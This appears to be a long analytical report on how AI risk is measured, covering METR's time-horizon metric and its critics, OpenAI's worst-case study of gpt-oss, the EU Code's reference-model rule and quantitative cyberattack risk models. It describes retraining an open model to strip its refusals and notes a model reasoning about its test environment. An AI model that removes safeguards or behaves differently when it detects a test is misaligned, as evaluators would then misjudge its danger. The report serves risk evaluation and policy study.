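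A sound equivalence also has a known scaling law, like the cube-root law for explosions. METR instead fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. An AI whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature.

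Tests should cover the conditions in which people will use the results. METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. It also reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

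Finally, the thing measured should not react to being measured. GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike hydrogen, does react, and METR also saw it reason about the test environment. Another problem is that developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. Any test made of such tasks resembles the training, so progress on it may be faster than progress elsewhere.

### METR's defence

Critics have also challenged the human times used in the conversion. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the human testers "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR's January note concedes some of this, saying that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired and that different conventions for timing them could change the horizons by a quarter or more. The note adds that its author has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

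His defence is that METR set out to measure the rate of growth, which is harder to get wrong than the horizon of any particular model and matters much more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the newer suite, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. This 61-fold rise is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. If METR had overestimated the length of all long tasks by a factor of two, GPT-5's true horizon would be 107 minutes and the doubling time would be 5.9 months. Halving GPT-5's horizon therefore lengthens the doubling time by only a fifth, much as a large error in a TNT factor causes a smaller error in distance.

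The trend does depend on the starting date and the choice of tasks. METR's figures for the time it takes the horizon to double are:

| Models released since | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Extrapolation is riskier still, because the outside reanalysis that disputes the 80% horizons found that four growth curves fit the data equally well but lead to different forecasts.

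Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the trend itself. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. He argues that this gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart predicts. If horizons on real work were shorter only by a constant factor, METR's growth rate would still hold. The objection is serious because METR defends that growth rate, but four months at one company is a short record. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, though it also relied on benchmarks, and METR describes much of the data as less robust.

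### From hours to danger

Even a perfect time horizon would leave out most of what makes a model dangerous: who wants to cause harm, whether they can use the model without its safeguards, what defences they would meet, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. An open-weight model and a closely monitored one could have the same horizon and pose very different risks. In the GovAI estimate for computer worms, a horizon could help estimate only the attackers' capability, not their willingness or the damage. That scenario also involves three months of AI-assisted work, or about 500 working hours, which is many times longer than the longest task in METR's suite.

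Evaluators use time horizons in judgements about danger, mostly to argue that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. In 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could automate AI research, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, partly because its horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This reasoning does not require predicting what attackers would do, because the AI itself would be doing the dangerous work. If that work takes people months, a model that struggles with a day's work is probably safe in this respect. The argument requires a dependable upper bound on the horizon.

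METR had no such bound for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator who assumes that a model is on the trend can't use the trend to discover that the model has jumped ahead. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, and METR warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

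It is difficult to estimate from a model's time horizon how much it speeds up research. METR's author says this would require records of how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its work. In a study published on 5 November 2026, METR instead examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff had guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

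METR cautioned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A measurement of progress on easily checked tasks thus became part of the case that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

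### Training compute

Regulators use a cruder equivalence, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation for language models is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data

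A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and a model's behavior can't change it. Developers may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

But the same number of operations produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, where the model practises solving problems. METR was likewise confident, in its study of Anthropic, that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. A compute threshold, like the reactor power used in the exclusion-distance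 rule of Edward Teller's committee, is not based on how harm would occur. It also becomes outdated in a way that a limit on power did not, because models trained with just under 10^25 operations are more capable every year.

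## gpt-oss: testing the most dangerous version of an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or see how others alter it, so it has to find out how dangerous the model is before release.

Developers of earlier open models usually sent the finished model harmful requests and reported how often it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would alter the model first. When they tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long written questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version with further training scored above OpenAI's estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts.

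Wallace and his co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, made that version. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, then tested the resulting models without releasing them. OpenAI also tracks whether its models can speed up AI research, but the team left this out of the study because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

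### The assumed adversary

The study considers an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, a seven-figure sum like this attacker's budget. Money alone therefore doesn't separate the attacker from a developer, so the assumption is mostly about know-how, which spreads more easily than money.

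Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker using OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than what most attackers could get. They removed the model's safeguards through further training. They also trained one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

### Biology

The main yardstick was o3, a model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025 but kept on its own servers. The researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and gave both models four biology tests:

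| Test | Task | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write about the five stages of making a biological weapon | about 20% | lower |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | one point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in published laboratory instructions | 54% | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in unpublished instructions from scientists' own work | 36.4% | lower |

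In the model card, o3 scores highest on tacit knowledge too. The two documents report on slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference means little in any case.

No model reached the expert score on either error-finding test, including gpt-oss, which the researchers had trained to find mistakes that o3 inserted into laboratory instructions. They added this training because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding errors.

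SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests, covering particular pathogens, basic laboratory methods, virology experiments that had gone wrong, and questions only a few specialists can answer. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model that also had a web browser. But according to OpenAI, SecureBio judged the retrained model less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower.

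### Hacking

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, mostly of school and university level, and kept the professional ones for the test. The training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

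They also built five small simulated networks, four of them easy. In the harder one, the model had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop. The researchers expected that a professional could break into all five, but every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. These scores couldn't be used to rank the models by danger, but they were good evidence that none of the models could then carry out a whole attack alone.

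The extra training helped less with hacking than with biology, partly because the original gpt-oss never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The web browser also helped little, since the model didn't use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something helpful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A model with better general abilities would therefore probably also be better at hacking, even if nobody trained it for that.

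An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this helps, the researchers fitted a formula to their results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for the model failing in the same way each time. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. If α were 0.5, those would be equivalent to only about 19 independent attempts. Making 367 attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before reaching that number.

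### From o3 to the "High" threshold

OpenAI says it weighed many considerations before releasing gpt-oss, but its central published argument is that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, even after retraining. Because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, it concluded that gpt-oss must be below it too.

Most of these tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack, and the 2025 laboratory trial suggests that written scores can exaggerate what novices achieve. Comparing gpt-oss with a reference model helps because, if a test exaggerates both models' abilities equally, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel out where the models differ in ways the test doesn't measure. For example, gpt-oss can't read images, which makes it less useful to someone with a puzzling result in a Petri dish.

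The evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 is fairly good. gpt-oss did worse on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, though it matched o3 on SecureBio's, and the margins of error on some tests are several points wide. Errors of that size matter because o3 was close to the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

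Outsiders can't check the judgement that o3 was below "High", because OpenAI has not published its criteria. On the tacit knowledge test, for example, every model scored above 63 per cent, which would place it ahead of about four in five individual experts, but none reached 80 per cent, the score of the experts' most common answers. Whether the models had reached expert level depends on which figure OpenAI uses. METR asked for clear criteria and raised the matter again after seeing the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. The study also included no novices, although the "High" threshold is about how much a model helps them.

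The outside review improved the study. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly met its most urgent requests, and OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account and had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

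### How bad is the worst case?

The experiment shows only what one team achieved with the data, tools and time it had, which is not necessarily the worst case named in the study's title. Its result is a lower bound on what someone could get out of gpt-oss, and an upper bound only for attackers who are no better equipped than OpenAI's researchers.

Wallace and colleagues list several things that a stronger attacker might improve. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their models used only basic tools. They also did not put back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They accept that doing so might help an attacker, but they had some evidence that it would help little, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had seen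 more biology data.

The model card calls these tests an attempt to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities". They come closer to that bound than tests of the released version do, but they can't rule out that a better attempt would find greater capabilities. More generally, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

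An attacker could use a version of the model that someone else has already retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and publishes the result. OpenAI had excluded this case from the review. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar route, in which a professional team removes a model's safeguards and posts the new version for ordinary users to download. A worst-case test should therefore assume the skills of the most capable group that might publish an altered model, whether or not that group means any harm.

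### Comparison with models already available

OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, or how much it would add to the danger from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. An attacker can pick the best model available, so withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm if an equally capable model is already public.

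On OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but usually not by much. It matched Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tacit knowledge and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It did not clearly differ from three rivals on the long-form questions. It was significantly better than all of them only on TroubleshootingBench.

The researchers did not give the rival models the same training, and on most tests they did not give them a browser. The rivals would probably have scored higher with equal treatment, so the comparison overstates what gpt-oss adds. Because the error is on the cautious side, it strengthens OpenAI's claim that the marginal risk was small. But the unequal treatment also means the study did not measure how dangerous the rivals already were when used by a skilled attacker.

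OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI concluded that, compared with them, gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. The new models strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although they did not make it any safer.

If every developer reasons like this, the accepted level of danger can rise step by step. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points above the best open model so far, the best score rises by 20 points, although each developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and conclude that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

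The "High" threshold is meant to stop the gradual rise, because its baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. It can do so only if a developer recognises when a model has reached it, which is why the missing criteria matter. Other developers of open models must also observe a similar limit.

### The EU Code's reference models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk, such as biological weapons. The developer then doesn't have to arrange an independent outside evaluation for that risk. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also don't have to publish summaries of safety documents for models with this status.

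*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. A developer that trains all three together might demonstrate the safety of Opus and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. The Code asks for the following evidence:

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | On the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or fully assessed, with acceptable risks and a report to the EU's AI Office | No materially different way of causing the harm |
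| Evidence about the model | The developer's own, or one for which it has everything a full assessment needs, including the parameters | Scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases |
| Other grounds for concern | No reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable | No known difference in design, abilities, safeguards or conditions of use that could materially raise the risk |

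The developer must leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If that model no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped. The developer must also run the benchmarks with at least the skill of the relevant attackers. For an open-weight model, that seems to require the kind of retraining OpenAI did.

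OpenAI probably could not have used o3 as the reference for gpt-oss under this rule. o3 was on the market in time and scored higher on nearly all of OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and cut off their access, which it can't do with gpt-oss. The Code lists the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk. DeepSeek's model was open too, but its published parameters might not have given OpenAI enough information for a full assessment.

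The safety chapter may not have applied to gpt-oss. It covers only what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", meaning models that pose systemic risk. If the H100 chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 2.1 million chip-hours would come to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

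The rule gives some protection against a gradual rise in danger. A model that was only partly assessed because it resembled a reference model apparently can't become the reference for the next one, so small increases should not accumulate. The protection is weaker for models from before July 2025, which can qualify as references without a full assessment. Under the Code, developers also decide which increases are negligible.

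### Open models in 2026

OpenAI's argument would be harder to make for a leading open model today. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the same lag applies in biology, open models had caught up with ChatGPT Agent by about July 2026, a year after OpenAI began treating it as "High". The developer of such a model could not argue that it is below "High", but could still argue that it is no worse than other open models, as Reflection did when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3.

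Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this description is partly the company's own. Staged release lets a developer learn from real use while it can still decide not to publish the parameters. But hosted use does not show what the model could do after hostile retraining, so the developer would still have to test that separately.

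Tse and colleagues call for such tests before any open release of a frontier model. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them. On this view, gpt-oss could be below the "High" threshold and still be too dangerous to publish. According to the framework, small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

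Another part of the framework weakens that warning. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and simpler testing for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open model of fixed ability would therefore need less testing, even though it could help an attacker just as much. That would make sense if defences improved at the same rate, but progress in closed models does not show that they have. The framework does recommend that developers also consider how well society could withstand an attack.

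Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Of the twelve company policies he surveyed, the most specific is from the AI company Magic. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer only to "terrorists" or describe nobody. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such description.

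OpenAI describes its adversary's skill, infrastructure and money, but not the size of its team or how long it has. Time matters because an attacker with a year can retry many more times than one with a week. The attacker's knowledge of biology is also unclear. The "High" threshold is about novices, but Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Both can be true if experts retrain the model and a novice uses it, but then the description needs to cover the experts as well as the novice.

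## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared AI models by their test scores and did not estimate how much harm any of them would do. In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit that grades AI companies' safety policies, tried to convert test scores into estimates of damage in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and estimates how much more damage attackers would do in a year if they used AI. Like Rasmussen's team in the 1970s, the researchers broke each event into steps and assigned a probability to each step.

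### From attackers to dollars

All nine risk models use the same formula:

expected harm in a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, that an attack has three steps, and that each success does $2 million of damage. AI then improves the attackers' chances at every step:

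| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Take over other machines | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Encrypt the data before anyone notices | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All three steps | 0.1 | 0.315 |
| Successes a year, out of 200 attempts | 20 | 63 |
| Damage a year | $40 million | $126 million |

The damage slightly more than triples, although no single step more than doubles. If defenders kept the last step at 0.25, the damage would be $63 million, so the formula also shows where protection would help most. Murray and colleagues divide up an increase like this by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On that measure, the last step accounts for about 60 per cent of the rise in this example, the middle step for 30 per cent and the break-in for 10 per cent.

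Errors multiply in the same way. An analyst who overestimated all six inputs by 20 per cent would get a total about three times the correct figure.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the factors in the formula.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI (the baseline).
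4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, of how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total.

In the first step, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then narrowed the combinations to nine. They favoured attacks that are already common and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI helps in most of the nine is therefore partly a result of this selection.

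The nine models divide an attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that the MITRE Corporation maintains. It lists 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, moving between machines and stealing data. A risk model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, and experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic given success at the one before. Multiplying these estimates therefore doesn't assume that the steps are independent, whereas General Electric treated its reactor shutdown devices as independent. But in the models each tactic can only succeed or fail, while a real intruder may partly succeed, for example by getting in but leaving traces that someone finds later.

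Murray and colleagues considered mapping a typical network in detail, but decided that there was too little data and that experts would have to estimate too many numbers. The coarser model they used instead makes each question harder to answer. For example, an expert has to give a single probability for moving between machines, even if the attacker does this several times and gets better at it.

The baseline figures come from government agencies, law enforcement, security companies and the press. Like the public incident databases, these sources contain few failed attacks, so data on how often individual steps succeed is scarce. A specialist reviewed each baseline with the finished figures in view, which may have biased their judgement towards those figures.

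### Test scores inside the chain

Nobody has measured how AI changes most of these factors, so Murray and colleagues inferred the changes from two public tests. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, and the AI has to find, exploit or repair each one. Because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked a security expert to check a sample.

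For each task, the experts then estimated how many attackers there would be, or how likely attackers would be to get into the network, if an AI model could do that task and all the easier ones. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence that the truth lay between the two. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

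The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, because the process took so much work (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, that scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked all the simulated answers for plausibility.

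This design lets anyone use a new AI model's test scores to look up its estimated risk without consulting the experts again. But the mechanistic estimate therefore relies on a proxy wherever AI enters the calculation. The causal steps are explicit, but the size of AI's effect on each one is a guess about what a test score implies.

In some scenarios, the guess goes far beyond what the benchmarks test. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench covers social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. Yet the largest increase in the study was for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. The simulated experts had to infer an AI model's skill at deceiving people from its skill at breaking software. They had other reasons to expect a large effect, such as AI's known ability to write personalised emails, but those reasons don't come from the benchmark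 score.

The choice of test also affects the estimates. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This could be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

### What the nine models produced

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when AI models could do 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks. The other was a hypothetical AI that could do all of them. Attackers are on a scale from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states:

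| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
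| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

Estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical AI raised the estimates significantly further. None of the four factors explained the increase in every scenario. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

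The two decreases are odd, because a skilled attacker could simply ignore a tool that didn't help. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 would slow such attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues found another cause in the way they turned answers into averages. For quantities such as the damage from an attack, they used a curve whose mean is:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

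Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $10 million but could be anything from $1 million to $199 million, with a mean of $40 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the damage is most likely $12 million and ranges from $6 million to $18 million, with a mean of $12 million. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the expected damage has fallen by 70 per cent because the second range is much narrower.

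The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues think this contributed to both decreases. These ranges also lowered individual factors in three of the scenarios where the total rose, so those totals are probably too low as well.

In the ransomware scenario for small firms, simulated and human experts nearly agreed on probabilities, with an average gap of 6 per cent and never more than 15. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. The formula includes three quantities, and if all three were 70 per cent lower, their product would be 37 times smaller. In the full risk model, the two groups' predicted increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

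Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts "more conservative", meaning that they gave lower numbers. In safety engineering, a conservative estimate errs towards overstating the danger, so in that sense the simulated experts were less conservative than the human ones. The human experts may still have overestimated how much AI helps attackers. Most of the experts and forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 biology trial expected AI to help novices more than it did.

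The human experts also disagreed with one another. Their estimates of quantities varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and a few very high estimates pulled the mean for total risk above the middle half of the distribution. Experts who know a subject well should be close to the consensus and give narrower ranges than those with unusual views. This held for some experts, but for others the width of the range had almost no relation to distance from the consensus (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty.

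Several simplifications push the estimates in a known direction:

| Simplification | Probable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers get past all of an AI model's safeguards | Too high |
| Defenders don't respond to better attacks | Too high |
| Each attack has only one route to success | Too low |
| Rare, extremely costly attacks have no separate treatment | Too low |
| Entirely new kinds of attack are absent | Total too low |

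It isn't clear which side outweighs the other. For a worst case, the most important omission is extreme losses, because the nine risk models estimate average yearly damage. In the data on computer worms and other cyber losses, much of the expected total comes from the few largest events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't easily allow for such events when they estimate a mean, and that a decision-maker might prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount.

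They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. That is reasonable where a comparison holds when the method changes, but it isn't safe for the two scenarios in which a narrow range may have turned an increase into a decrease.

### Modelling whether a threshold is crossed

A regulator may not need a damage estimate in dollars. Airliner rules, for example, require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and the regulator only has to decide whether a design meets that limit. AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks mostly contain no numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found a few exceptions. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and a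 2023 draft from OpenAI suggested treating an AI model as high-risk if it more than doubled hackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure without a known explanation.

Jackson and her co-authors, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that an AI model has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When someone enters new evidence, the program recalculates the other probabilities.

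A network with only two variables and one piece of evidence shows how this works. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, the chance that phishing has crossed the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it can't, 5 per cent. The overall chance is then

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23 per cent.

Now the AI model passes a test that 90 per cent of AI models with the skill would pass, and 20 per cent of those without it. The chance that it has the skill rises to

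(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75 per cent,

and the chance that it has crossed the threshold rises to 39 per cent. The network also works backwards. If investigators found, before any test, that phishing had crossed the threshold, the chance that the AI model had the skill would rise from 40 to 87 per cent.

SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler. Their structure lets users calculate the overall chance of a successful attack, but not most other probabilities, such as the chance that one step succeeded if another did. The Berkeley proposal would include defences as variables and estimate, for example, the probabilities that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. It would therefore need many more input probabilities. A variable that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those states.

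The proposal is also at an earlier stage. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues list variables such a network might contain and sources of evidence for them, and call the variables in their diagram illustrative. Their sample threshold is met if AI has changed attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or has caused a "rapid or dramatic shift". They admit that this wording has some of the vagueness they criticise in company policies. People can use a network to agree on what would count as a dramatic shift, but not to decide how much of one to accept, which Jackson and colleagues call a question for society rather than statistics.

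The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop. This matters for cyberattacks because better attacks lead to better defences, which lead attackers to change their methods. Representing that cycle takes either an extended network or a series of networks, one for each period.

### Checking a risk model without the catastrophe

Twenty-two specialists discussed both approaches at a workshop in 2026. In their report on it, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues write that the central difficulty is checking a risk model against the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Without that check, the model does not deserve much trust. They and the workshop's participants suggest several partial substitutes.

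In backtesting, an analyst gives the risk model only the information available at some past date and compares its predictions with what happened next. The Berkeley threshold paper reports a small example from phishing, though it does not present it as a backtest. A 2022 study by Lohn and Jackson assumed that human experts could get 30 per cent of recipients to click. AI matched that rate only under the study's optimistic assumptions about AI progress. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others, automated AI messages got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same as messages from human experts, while ordinary phishing messages got 12 per cent. The earlier study had set both the experts' success rate and its main expectations of AI too low.

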